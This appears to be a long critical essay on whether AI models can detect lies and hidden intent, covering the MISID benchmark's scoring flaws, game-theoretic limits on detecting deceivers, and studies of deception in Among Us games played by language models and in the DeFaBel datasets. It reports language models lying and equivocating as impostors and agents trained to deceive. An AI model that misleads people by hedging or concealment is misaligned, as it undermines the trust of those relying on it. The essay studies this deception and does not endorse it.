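The cap is meant to stop a model from earning high marks for a fluent story based on wrong facts. If τ were 20 (the real value isn't public), an explanation that the judge marked at 80 would score 20 when the model got the lie wrong.

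The cap has a large effect. The text models were right about lies 44.25% of the time on average, so the cap applied to at least 55.75% of their explanations of hidden intent. With τ at 20, even perfect explanations would average only 55.4 out of 100. The other two explanation scores have no such cap. In all 19 sets of results without FRACTAM, a method that Lin and colleagues propose, the score for explaining hidden intent is lower than the score for explaining lies. The cap alone could have caused this gap, so it doesn't show that hidden intent is harder to explain.

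The scoring can also penalise a correct answer about intent. In the example where Austria keeps its promise and then attacks, a model might realise that Austria wants Italian territory but wrongly conclude that its offer of support was a lie. The model would score no more than τ even though it found the hidden intent, which is what the task is meant to test.

### What the models scored

Lin and colleagues tested nine models on video and ten on text, without training any of them on the task. The last column of this table gives the majority baseline, calculated from the label counts for the whole dataset.

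| | Video models, average | Text models, average | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 79.02% | 81.73% | 70.7% ("calm") |
| Subjectivity | 89.43% | 87.04% | 82.3% ("subjective") |
| Identity | 34.35% | 45.05% | Unknown |
| Lies | 45.34% | 44.25% | 55.3% ("truth") |
| Hidden intent, out of 100 | 29.73 | 34.22 | Not applicable |

The models seem much better at reading emotions than at anything strategic, where they do badly. But an emotion score of about 80% is not that impressive, because the players are calm in seven segments out of ten and a model could score about 70% by answering "calm" every time. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.91% on emotion, which is below that baseline.

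On lies, the averages are about ten percentage points lower than the score for always answering "truth". Only two of the 19 results beat that baseline, Grok-4-Fast with 61.54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 57.69%, both working with text. MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest score, 23.08%. If all its answers were either "truth" or "lie", reversing them all would give 76.92%, higher than any model scored in the test. One possible explanation is that the test set contains mostly one label and MiniMax-M2.1 tends to answer with the other.

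The identity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, and Lin and colleagues don't give the mix of roles needed to calculate one. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, random guessing gets about 27% of the roles right in Avalon but 68% in Mafia, where nearly everyone is a bystander. A score of 45% would be well above chance in Avalon but well below it in Mafia. The partial credit for naming the right side makes the comparison even harder.

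Lin and colleagues also didn't establish a human baseline by asking people to watch the games without knowing the roles and answer the same questions, so a hidden-intent score of 34 could be far below what people can do or close to it. People might not do well, since the Diplomacy players were poor at catching lies. The videos may partly answer this, because comparing the players' elimination votes with the real roles would show how well people in the game identified their opponents.

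Lin and colleagues also argue that models often guess a label correctly without understanding why, because the explanation scores "consistently trail" the accuracies. The text models, for example, average 44.25% for detecting lies and 42.51 for explaining them. But DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 all scored higher for explaining lies than for detecting them, as did Gemini 3 Flash, with 57.58 against 53.88%. A difference of two points also means very little, because the detection score is a percentage of correct answers and the explanation score is an average mark from a model judge.

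### The size of the test

Lin and colleagues don't state how many items they used to test the models, but the scores suggest that the judge gave whole-number marks to about 26 explanations from each model. Of the 19 hidden-intent scores without FRACTAM, 18 equal a whole number divided by 26, rounded to two decimal places. GPT-4o's score of 39.77 on video, for example, is 1,034 divided by 26. The remaining score, 49.52, is a whole number divided by 52. A random two-decimal score would have about a one-in-four chance of matching a whole number divided by 26, so 18 out of 19 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

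The other strategic scores suggest the same thing. Thirteen of the 19 lie scores are multiples of 1/26, including Grok-4-Fast's 61.54% (16 out of 26) and MiniMax's 23.08% (6 out of 26). Seventeen of the identity scores are multiples of 1/26 or 1/52, which would fit a rule that gave half a point for naming the right side. Some scores don't fit, possibly because Lin and colleagues tested those models on different items or averaged several runs. The emotion scores don't generally follow the pattern, which may be because models judge emotion in each segment but judge roles and aims once per player in each game. Two games with 13 players each would give 26 such items.

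If this inference is right, the test is far too small for most comparisons people might want to make. For a model that gets half of 26 items right, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. If the test set resembled the whole dataset, always answering "truth" would get 14 or 15 items right on average. The best model, Grok-4-Fast, got 16, and an average model got about 12. So the results don't show that Grok-4-Fast detects lies better than always answering "truth" would, or that most models do worse. Averaging over many models doesn't solve the problem, because they probably all answered questions about much the same few players.

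The 55.3% baseline also becomes less certain, because it comes from labels on 3,962 segments. The proportion of "truth" labels could be quite different in a sample of 26, especially if each item covers a player's whole game.

### Video and written descriptions

Lin and colleagues conclude that video makes strategic reasoning worse and that text models do better "across all strategic metrics". But in their own results, video models average higher than text models for lies, at 45.34% compared with 44.25%. A video model, Gemini 3 Flash, also has the best hidden-intent score without FRACTAM, 49.52.

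The group averages are a poor way to compare video with text because the groups contain different models. Five of the nine video models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, against two of the ten text models, and Qwen models did badly with either kind of input. Without them, the average for hidden intent is 37.2% on video and 37.0% on text, so the gap nearly disappears. The video models then lead on lies, by 52.0% to 46.7%, while the text models still lead on identity, by 50.8% to 43.6%.

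Three models took the test in both forms, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model | Identity: video / text | Lies: video / text | Hidden intent: video / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.15% / 51.92% | 50.16% / 49.84% | 39.77 / 41.23 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 53.37% / 57.69% | 53.82% / 61.54% | 32.69 / 40.85 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.46% / 17.31% | 30.77% / 34.62% | 22.12 / 23.27 |

Text scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, so the effect may be real. It is smaller than the group averages suggest, at least for identity, where the mean gap is 4.6 percentage points instead of 10.7. If there were 26 items, one item would be worth 3.8 points, and Qwen3.5-Plus's two accuracy gaps would each be a difference of one item. Of the three models, only Grok-4-Fast's hidden-intent score changes much.

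Lin and colleagues gave the "text-only" models written descriptions of the players' visible behaviour alongside the transcript. The experiment therefore compares video and text as ways of presenting what the players did, and even a real effect wouldn't show that models reason better without visual information. A model that does better with text may be bad at noticing a nervous glance in a video but able to use the glance once someone has described it. Testing whether visible behaviour helps at all would have required a third condition with the transcript alone.

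Kang and colleagues compared a transcript alone with a transcript plus images and found little difference. Adding one video frame to the transcript raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 66.3% to 69.4%, but its accuracy on statements that were actually true or false fell from 39.4% to 38.6%.

Lin and colleagues think the video results are poor because models rely too much on the words. They report that when a player's words and face conflict, video models ignore the face and invent visual details that match the words. This is plausible, and it would be a serious weakness in a lie detector. But they don't report how often it happened, and they blame it for the low average score on hidden intent without testing the link. They could have compared scores on the 1,542 segments that have a high level of conflict between words and behaviour to scores on the other 2,420.

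As of early December 2026, MISID appears to have no later version, no replication and no published results for newer models. The tested models date from 2024 to early 2026, so it is unknown whether the best current models would also score low.

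## Why one statement reveals little about a speaker with something to hide

Better models could make hidden intent easier to recognise, but part of the difficulty lies in the evidence available. Listeners can learn something about a speaker's side from a statement only if players on the other side would be less likely to make it, and a speaker with something to hide tries to say what an honest player would say. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much evidence such a statement provides, and game theory explains why it often provides almost none.

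### Bayes' rule in a game of Werewolf

In a seven-player game with two werewolves and no seer, a villager on the first day faces six other players and therefore 15 possible pairs of wolves. Any one of the six, say Anna, belongs to five of those pairs, so the probability that she is a wolf is one third, or odds of 1 to 2.

Under Bayes' rule, the villager updates these odds by multiplying:

odds after a statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

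The likelihood ratio is the probability that Anna would make the statement if she were a wolf, divided by the probability if she were a villager. If she lets slip something that a wolf would say in 20% of games and a villager in 2%, the ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 2, and the probability that she is a wolf rises to 83%. If she guards her words, and the best clue is a phrase found in 12% of wolves' statements and 10% of villagers', the ratio is 1.2, the odds become 1.2 to 2, and the probability rises only to 37.5%.

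Evidence about Anna also affects everyone else, because there are exactly two wolves. After her slip, each of the five pairs that include her is ten times as likely as each of the ten that don't, so every other player's probability of being a wolf falls from 33% to 23%. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise applies Bayes' rule to whole assignments of roles to model what players of One Night Ultimate Werewolf should believe.

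If statements are independent, their ratios multiply. To reach a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, from starting odds of 1 to 2, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 18. The last column of this table adds one revealing act with a ratio of 4, such as a last-minute change of vote that wolves make four times as often as villagers.

| Likelihood ratio of each statement | Probability after one statement | Statements needed for 90% | Statements needed after the revealing vote |
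|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 37.5% | 16 | 9 |
| 1.05 | 34.4% | 60 | 31 |
| 1 | 33.3% | Never | Never |

The vote on its own raises the probability to 67%, which would take eight statements at 1.2.

These numbers are too optimistic, for two reasons. First, they assume that every statement contains the cue. Most of Anna's statements won't, and each one without it is slight evidence that she is a villager (88% of wolves' statements lack it, against 90% of villagers'). If Anna is a wolf and the villager counts every statement, she would have to make about 1,400, on average, before the villager could be 90% sure of her role. A cue that appears in 60% of wolves' statements and 50% of villagers' is also 1.2 times as common among wolves, and it would still take about 140 statements. In the MISID games, about 12 players share between 154 and 555 turns, so an average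 player speaks about 13 to 46 times.

Second, statements by the same person aren't independent. If Anna says "honestly" in every message because she has always talked that way, the sixteenth "honestly" adds almost no evidence to the first. A villager who multiplies the odds by 1.2 each time will become more confident than the evidence justifies.

The probability that a speaker is hiding something also depends on how common such speakers are. Two wolves among six strangers is a very high rate. In ordinary traffic, perhaps only one speaker in a thousand is hiding something, and a statement ten times as likely to come from such a speaker as from anyone else would then raise the probability to only about 1%.

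### When both types say the same thing

Economists use signalling games to study why the ratio would be as low as 1.2. In these games, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, called the sender's type. The sender sends a signal, and the receiver responds to it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing about the type.

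Suppose that villagers always open a game with "I'm a villager" and wolves keep quiet. Silence would get the wolves voted out, and they can say the same words without penalty, so they will start saying them too. Once both types say them every time, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the statement gives no evidence of the speaker's role. The same happens in Diplomacy when a loyal Austria and a treacherous one both offer Italy support.

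Talk of this kind is called "cheap" because a message has no direct effect on what anyone wins or loses. It matters only through how the listener reacts. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium in which messages carry no information. A listener who expects babble ignores it, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Jin and colleagues found an example in a three-player game with two werewolves and a Robber, who can secretly swap cards with one of them at night. Without discussion, there is an equilibrium in which the Robber swaps with either werewolf at random, votes for that player and always wins. The same equilibrium survives if the players may talk first but all ignore the talk. In the equilibria Jin and colleagues found where the werewolves do listen, the Robber does best by leaving them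 with a 50% belief that no swap took place, whatever the Robber did.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want some of the same things. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a car needs between 0 and 100 hours of repairs, with every number equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly the hours it needs, and the mechanic, who knows the number, wants to work ten hours more. If the owner believed the mechanic's figure, the mechanic would add ten, so exact figures aren't credible. But the mechanic can credibly say "under 30" or "over 30", and the owner will order the middle of that range, 15 hours or 65. If the car needs exactly 30, the mechanic would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The mechanic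 therefore prefers to say "under 30" when the car needs less than 30 and "over 30" when it needs more. A mechanic who wants 25 or more extra hours can't credibly say anything about how many the car needs.

Wolitzky lists two cases in which no equilibrium is informative. One is a zero-sum game, where the receiver loses whatever the sender gains. The other is a game where the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Werewolf is close to both, because the teams have opposite interests and nearly every player wants the others to vote for someone else. Diplomacy is different because Austria and Italy can both gain from an attack on Munich, even if Austria plans to turn on Italy a year later. Austria's offer may therefore be good evidence about its orders this turn but almost useless as evidence about its longer-term aim.

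Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that two people can sometimes achieve more by talking at length than with a single message, even when only one of them has private information. But in a two-player zero-sum game, neither side can gain from talking, no matter how long the conversation lasts. Either side can guarantee itself the result it would have had without any talk, the listener by ignoring what the speaker says and the speaker by saying nothing informative.

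### Acts that cost something or can be checked

A signal can separate the types if it costs a deceiver more than it costs an honest player. Let B be what a player gains when the others believe them. The signal works if

cost to an honest player < B < cost to a deceiver

because honest players will then pay for it and deceivers won't. A vote that gets a werewolf eliminated, for example, is free for a villager, but it costs the other wolf half the team.

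An act that requires a sacrifice does not prove sincerity, since a deceiver will make the sacrifice when the benefit B is large enough. When Austria keeps its promise and then attacks, it gives up one army's turn to provide the support and gains undefended territory. A loyal Austria would have given the same support, so Italy still cannot tell the two types apart, even from an action. Italy would learn more from an action that would undermine a planned attack, such as Austria moving its armies away from the border.

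A lie fails when it is checked, however easy it was to tell. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where a speaker can say anything without penalty, and checkable claims, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Conversations in hidden-role games move between the two. "I'm a villager" is cheap talk until the game reveals the speaker's role, while an Among Us player who claims to have been alone in a room could be contradicted by someone else who was there.

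### What an uninformed majority can achieve

If the wolves act exactly like villagers and there is no detective (Werewolf's seer), the villagers can do no better than eliminate players at random. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved this in *Mafia* for a version of the game in which anyone voted out reveals their role.

Random elimination needs a procedure, because mafia members would otherwise vote only for citizens. In the proof, everyone announces a number at the same moment. The players add up the numbers, divide by the number of players still alive, and use the remainder to pick the victim. The result is random as long as one citizen chooses at random, and the citizens can carry out the vote while they are in the majority.

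The mafia can follow any strategy the citizens adopt, including any rule about what to say in the discussion. If they behave exactly as citizens would, the strategy can't pick them out, and the vote falls on a mafia member no more often than it would by chance. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about a larger class of games: members of the hidden team must send messages that some honest player might have sent, or they give themselves away at once.

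This is very bad for the citizens. The two sides have comparable chances when the size of the mafia is in proportion to the square root of the number of players. In the simulations run by Braverman and colleagues, the break-even size was about 0.64 times the square root, so 64 mafia members would have an even chance against more than 9,900 citizens. (Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected to the way they had stated their theorem, but confirmed the square-root result with a different proof.)

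For small games, Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a formula that works backwards from the end. Let w(n, m) be the probability that the mafia win with n players left, m of them mafia, just before a vote. For the game with Anna in it,

w(7, 2) = 5/7 × w(5, 2) + 2/7 × w(5, 1) = 5/7 × 13/15 + 2/7 × 8/15 = 27/35

The first term covers the case where the vote removes a villager, and the second covers the case where it removes a wolf. So two wolves who reveal nothing beat five villagers 77% of the time. Villagers who win noticeably more than 23% of such games must be getting information from somewhere.

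Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, found an exception to the rule that wolves should always go along with the random vote. When equal numbers of wolves and villagers remain and the random vote selects a wolf, the wolves can all vote for one villager instead and force a tie. With two on each side, this raises their chance of winning from 75% to 87.5%. The situation never arises in the seven-player game, where votes take place with seven, five or three players alive. Forcing the tie exposes every wolf, so the wolves do it only when the villagers no longer have the numbers to outvote them.

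A mafia making up 1% of the players would almost certainly win a large enough game with no detective. Braverman and colleagues proved that with a single detective, the citizens keep a real chance of winning, however large the game, if the mafia make up less than one player in 49. The detective spends many nights checking people at random, privately sends the confirmed citizens a list of one another's names, and then asks everyone to vote to eliminate the detective. The game reveals the dead player's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The people on the list can then coordinate in secret, as the mafia do.

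A mafia member could also claim to be the detective, but the citizens would eliminate every claimant in turn, so the false claimants would die and gain nothing. The claim is believable because the claimant will be eliminated and the citizens can then check whether it was true. Wang points out that in many real games, nobody announces the role of a player who has been voted out. The strategy then fails because the detective's death no longer confirms the claim.

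### Working back from behaviour to aims

Villagers want to know which side a player is on, but Italy already knows that it is talking to Austria and needs to work out what Austria wants. Cognitive scientists model this kind of reasoning as "inverse planning". Planning starts with an aim and looks for actions that would achieve it, and an observer can run the process backwards by asking which aim would make the observed actions sensible. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule as

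P(aim, given the action) ∝ P(action, given the aim) × P(aim)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule again, but the observer doesn't need statistics on how often wolves use a certain phrase. To estimate the likelihood, the observer imagines having each aim in turn and asks how good the action would be as a way of achieving it. If an Austrian army moves next to an undefended Italian city, the move is excellent preparation for an attack and a waste of time for an ally, so an attack becomes more likely.

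The inference also depends on what the observer assumes about the people involved. In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice and Bob share several dishes at a meal. A standard model would conclude that each wanted to try several dishes, but people also consider what kind of relationship the two have. Italy has a similar problem interpreting Austria's decision to leave a border open. The open border could be a sign of trust between allies, or Austria may just need the army elsewhere.

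All this works well on someone who isn't thinking about the observer. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated what happens when the person under observation does think about it. A buyer walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and eats it. A seller watches, sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The values the buyer places on the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. The simulation adds one layer of suspicion at a time:

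1. A naive buyer chooses whichever fruit is worth the walk. If this buyer walks eight steps to the apple, the seller infers that an apple is worth at least about 8 to the buyer and charges just under that.
2. A buyer who foresees this will take a nearby apple even when they would much rather have the orange, so that the seller underprices oranges.
3. A seller who foresees that will ignore the choice of a nearby apple and price the fruits equally. But the seller still treats a long walk to the apple as strong evidence, because few buyers would go that far for a bluff.
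4. A buyer who foresees even this has little room left for tricks, and mostly behaves like the buyer in step 2.

When the apple is very close, the buyer in step 2 takes it whatever their preferences, so the choice reveals nothing about those preferences. This is called pooling, and it arises here without anyone programming the buyer to deceive. Bluffing requires more travel when the apple is farther away, so the choice becomes informative again once the distance is great enough.

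In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) explicitly rewarded agents for deception. Their agents play a game in which a blue team tries to rescue a general, a red player tries to kill him, and nobody can speak. They gave some red agents a bonus for every action that would lower other players' belief in their true role, measured by the logarithm of a ratio much like the one in Bayes' rule. By the end of training, blue agents assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when facing these deceivers and 0.707 when facing ordinary red agents. An estimate based only on team sizes would give 0.659.

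The data are too noisy to support Aitchison and colleagues' conclusion that deception left the blue team worse off than if it had observed nothing. With only four training runs of each kind, the 95% intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap and both include 0.659. The drop is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is very uncertain. The deceivers also gained little from deception, as their average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 in a game where a loss counts as −10.

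### Liars make mistakes

Real liars are much less skilled than the proofs about Mafia assume. The proofs assume wolves who know exactly how a villager would behave and can imitate it without effort. Carminati and colleagues chose this assumption as a worst case, and Migdał notes that his model leaves out any player who blushes when accused. Real wolves forget what they said two rounds ago, and they have to invent the suspicions of someone who doesn't know who the wolves are.

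The objection is right, and there are good reasons to expect such mistakes. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about one another to an average depth of only 1.6 levels, and the computation needed for exact reasoning grows exponentially with the number of levels. People also differ greatly in how they lie. According to research cited in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, some people tell the truth and others lie, whatever the consequences. So some cues should remain, and wolves should do worse than 77% against attentive villagers.

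But the mistakes of careless liars don't help much in detecting careful ones. Suppose that one wolf in five is careless and shows a certain cue in half of their statements, while careful wolves show it in 5%, the same rate as villagers. Wolves as a group then show it in 14% of statements, and the likelihood ratio is 2.8. One cue raises the probability that Anna is a wolf to 58%. If her next statement also contains the cue, the probability rises to 91%, because she is now very likely to be a careless wolf. The cue doesn't help detect careful wolves, however many statements the villager hears. A detector based on it would do better than chance on average, but only because it detects careless wolves.

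Careless players can also learn. Kopparapu and colleagues trained software agents to play a game modelled on Among Us, with one impostor and four crewmates. In the runs where the crew came to win most often, the crewmates quickly became better at identifying the impostor. By the end of training they were no better at it than crews in the other runs, which the researchers think is probably because the impostor had improved too. If the theory is right, measurements of wording cues in human games should show something similar. The ratios should mostly be close to 1, and should shrink when experienced players know what their opponents are listening for. A cue learned from one group of players may therefore fail on another.

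The theory also predicts that claims that require no sacrifice will add less information than acts that do or that can be checked, and that the value of claims will depend on how easily the other side can copy them. Xu and colleagues report results consistent with this. In Mafia, where everyone can claim to be a bystander, adding players' claims to the record of eliminations left their method's accuracy at 70%, barely above the 68% expected from guessing. In Avalon, which has several special roles to claim, adding claims raised accuracy from 28% to 33%.

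## What deceptive speakers say and whether their wording gives them away

A deceiver's wording might differ from an honest speaker's for two reasons. Lying may take enough effort to change how the deceiver writes, or the deceiver may resort to vague statements because they are harder to disprove. Researchers have looked for both effects in messages from people and from language models, and have found mostly weak signs of them.

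### Falsification, concealment and equivocation

David Buller and Judee Burgoon introduced interpersonal deception theory in 1996 to explain how people deceive someone who can answer back, and how they adjust when that person seems suspicious. The theory, which EBSCO's *Interpersonal deception theory* summarises, divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example of each from games of Among Us between language models:

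- Falsification is saying something the speaker knows to be false. A player who was in Electrical after a kill says "I was in Medbay the whole time".
- Concealment is leaving out something that matters. A player says "I finished my tasks quickly" and doesn't mention that someone died nearby.
- Equivocation is vague or non-committal speech that misleads without stating a falsehood. A player says "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened".

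The example of equivocation shows how hard these categories are to apply. If the speaker is the killer, they saw exactly what happened, so the sentence is false and should be classed as falsification.

Steven McCornack had reached a similar division in 1992, starting from Grice's work on conversation. Grice thought people can understand one another because they expect a speaker to follow certain norms. *Deception, trust, and credibility*, a university thesis, lists these as quantity (give enough information), quality (say only what you believe), relation (stay on the subject) and manner (be clear). For McCornack, deceiving someone means deliberately breaking one of these norms to mislead them. Falsification breaks quality, concealment breaks quantity and equivocation breaks manner. McCornack's account also covers changing the subject, which breaks relation. For example, if Italy asks about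 the army on its border and Austria replies with a warning about France, Austria has changed the subject, though it may have said nothing false or vague.

Much of the older evidence concerns only one of these forms, falsification. In *Interpersonal deception* (1994), Buller, Burgoon and colleagues noted that researchers had typically studied people who were falsifying information with no one there to respond. But a speaker with a hidden aim often does not need to falsify anything. For example, if Austria keeps its promise of support and then attacks Italy, it has deceived Italy only by concealing its plan.

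### What language models said in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us in which Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.2 played every role. They ran 100 games with each of eleven combinations of crewmates and impostors. At every meeting, the surviving players discussed for three rounds and then voted. Google's Gemini labelled the resulting 34,882 statements by kind of speech act and by form of deception.

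Almost all the statements were directives, meaning statements meant to get the listener to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next". Milkowski and Weninger report an overall share of 98%, but their figures for the two sides (99.3% for crewmates and 98.1% for impostors) imply a share nearer 99%. Impostors made slightly more "representatives" (1.7% of their statements, compared with 0.5% of crewmates'), which commit the speaker to something being true, such as an alibi or a denial.

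A representative is 3.4 times as likely to come from an impostor, but representatives are too rare to help much. At these rates, an observer who starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance that a player is an impostor would need to hear more than 300 of that player's statements, on average, to become 90% sure. A whole game contained about 32 statements across all players.

Even these figures rest on unstable labels. When Milkowski and Weninger ran Gemini three times over all the statements, it gave the same speech-act label in every run for only 40.9% of them. They call this variation minor, but it is hard to reconcile with their main result. If 98% of the statements had been labelled directives in each run, at least 94% would have had the same label all three times. In at least one run, Gemini must have given about a fifth or more of the statements a label other than directive. The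 98% presumably comes from a single run or a majority vote.

Gemini classed 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and left 6.0% unclassified. These labels were more consistent, with 87.2% the same in all three runs, though agreement is easy to reach when one label is so common. A bigger problem is that the categories include no option for honest statements, and Milkowski and Weninger report the mix of categories for crewmates as well as impostors. The 91.2% may therefore mostly reflect how vaguely Llama talks as either crewmate or impostor.

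The low figures for the other two forms are also doubtful. A labeller can't recognise concealment without knowing what the speaker left out, and can easily miss a lie when reading only the words. Yuan and colleagues checked models' claims against the game log and found that 22.1% of impostors' checkable claims were false, ten times the share that Gemini classed as falsification. The two studies used different models and counted different things, so the gap doesn't measure how many lies Gemini missed.

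Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56) and concluded that impostors become more evasive as suspicion grows. But they measured the amount of equivocation per game, and each ejection requires a meeting at which everyone speaks, so more meetings would produce more equivocation even if impostors talked the same way throughout. They also report that impostors under suspicion turned to explanations and denials. But representatives, the category that includes explanations and denials, made up only 1.2% of what impostors said before an ejection, compared with 1.7% overall.

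None of the forms of deception predicted who won. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, so an extra equivocal statement left the odds of winning unchanged. The number of impostors and whether the crew ejected anyone did predict the outcome.

Llama may prefer vagueness because of its training. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that developers train models not to state falsehoods but do little to discourage hedging, so a model with a reason to mislead will hedge. This is plausible, but they tested only Llama, so they could not compare it with a model trained differently. A stronger model might lie more often or be better at telling when a lie is safe.

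### The same claim from a believer and a disbeliever

Labels like Gemini's describe the content of a statement. To find out whether lying changes a person's wording, researchers need texts in which some people sincerely make a claim and others make it without believing it. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger collected three sets of such texts, which they call DeFaBel. They count a text as deceptive if its writer doesn't believe the claim it argues for, whether or not the claim is true. An argument that the Earth is flat is therefore honest if its writer thinks the Earth is flat, and deceptive if its writer thinks it is round.

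For the first set, which is in German, the researchers took 50 questions about common misconceptions, asked 161 people what they believed, and kept the 30 topics on which beliefs varied most. Another 171 people then wrote arguments in response to prompts such as "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", and afterwards reported whether they believed the claim. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive.

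The weakness of this design is that people who argue for a claim may talk themselves into it. For the second set, also in German, Velutharambath and colleagues therefore recorded beliefs first:

1. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump" and "Camels store water in their hump", and picked the one statement out of ten that they believed most strongly.
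2. They confirmed the choice and explained their reasons.
3. They wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The instructions promised a bonus for convincing arguments and warned that the texts would appear on a public forum.

This produced 968 texts, half of them deceptive. The third set contains 804 texts, also half deceptive, collected by the same procedure in English from people in the United Kingdom.

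Psychologists have proposed many ways such texts might differ. If lying is hard work, liars would write shorter and simpler sentences, with fewer words like "but" and "except" that draw distinctions. If they want to distance themselves from the lie, they would use "I" less. Invented events would contain fewer sights, sounds, times and places than remembered ones, and liars would avoid details that someone could check. Velutharambath and colleagues tested many of these cues, using word-counting software and other measures. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three sets.

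They also examined four English datasets from other researchers, where some cues did reach significance. The correlations were still weak, between about −0.2 and 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The cues were also inconsistent across datasets. In three of the four, a varied vocabulary was associated with lying, although it is supposed to be a sign of honesty. A standard score for "authentic" language was associated with honesty in two datasets and with lying in the other two.

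The cues tested in DeFaBel may still have small effects, even though none was significant. With about 800 texts and dozens of cues, a real correlation of 0.1 could easily fail to reach significance. Some correlations about as weak as DeFaBel's were significant in one of the comparison datasets, which has nearly nine times as many texts as the English set. Comparing each writer's honest and deceptive texts would have been a more sensitive test than pooling everyone's texts. But a cue with a correlation of 0.1 would be of little use to someone judging a single message.

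Computer classifiers did no better. Velutharambath and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers on the cues and fine-tuned BERT-family language models on the texts. They tested the models on topics absent from the training data and averaged the F1 scores for deceptive and truthful texts, so random guessing would score about 50 out of 100. Scores were close to 50 on the two later DeFaBel sets, and every model did worse than chance on the first set.

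### Language models that answer "truthful"

Velutharambath and colleagues also gave the texts to general-purpose language models that they had not trained on the task. The prompt explained that an author might hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. With a simple version of this prompt, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 14B and GPT-4o mini all labelled most of the DeFaBel texts as truthful.

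Two writers believed that camels store fat in their humps, and two believed that they store water. In each pair, one writer argued for what they believed and the other argued for the opposite answer. Mistral called all four writers truthful and described both the fat texts and the water texts as accurate, so it was apparently judging whether each text sounded plausible. Perfect knowledge of camels would make Mistral more likely to misjudge the writer who believed in water but argued for fat, because that text is correct and doesn't reveal the writer's false belief.

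Asking the smaller models to reason step by step before answering reversed their bias, and they then labelled most texts deceptive. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards "truthful" with every prompt. The best scores on DeFaBel were mostly between 53 and 57. One prompt reached 73, largely because it led the model to label everything deceptive. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, but even a more capable model can use only the evidence in the text.

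### Why classifiers do well on other datasets

The same classifiers did much better on DecOp, a dataset of opinions about issues such as abortion and cannabis, where conventional classifiers and fine-tuned models scored between 70 and 80. Velutharambath and colleagues think that much of this success comes from artefacts, which are patterns that the collection method accidentally tied to the labels. A classifier that learns such a pattern will do well on that dataset without learning how liars write.

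Several findings suggest that the cues classifiers use to detect lies may come from how a dataset was collected rather than from how liars write. Datasets collected in similar ways have similar cues, while other datasets have different ones. The classifiers succeed where the text has regular surface patterns and fail where it has none. Language models also improved on two of the datasets, to scores of 70 or more, when the prompt included labelled examples close in meaning to the text being judged. If the evidence of lying were in a writer's style, examples on a similar subject shouldn't help so much.

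Some possible artefacts are easy to see. In certain collections of hotel reviews, real guests wrote the honest reviews and researchers asked other people to write the fake ones, so a classifier may only be learning to tell the two groups apart. In a collection of opinions, the side a text takes can indicate whether it is honest. Suppose 80% of the writers favour legalising cannabis, and each writes one text for their own side and one for the other. Then 80% of the texts in favour are honest and 80% of those against are deceptive. A classifier could score 80% by recognising which side a text takes, but it would fail on a group with different politics. Testing on new topics might not expose this, because people who agree about cannabis often agree about abortion too.

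Velutharambath and colleagues didn't establish which artefacts, if any, their classifiers had used on DecOp. The cues in DecOp could instead be real, and DeFaBel could be an unusually hard case. Few people care much about camels' humps, whereas someone arguing against their own view on a moral question may feel a discomfort that changes their language. DeFaBel's writers were also trying to persuade, and Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a practised argument sounds the same whether or not its author believes it. These writers may not even have been lying in the ordinary sense, since they were following a researcher's instructions, like students in a debating contest.

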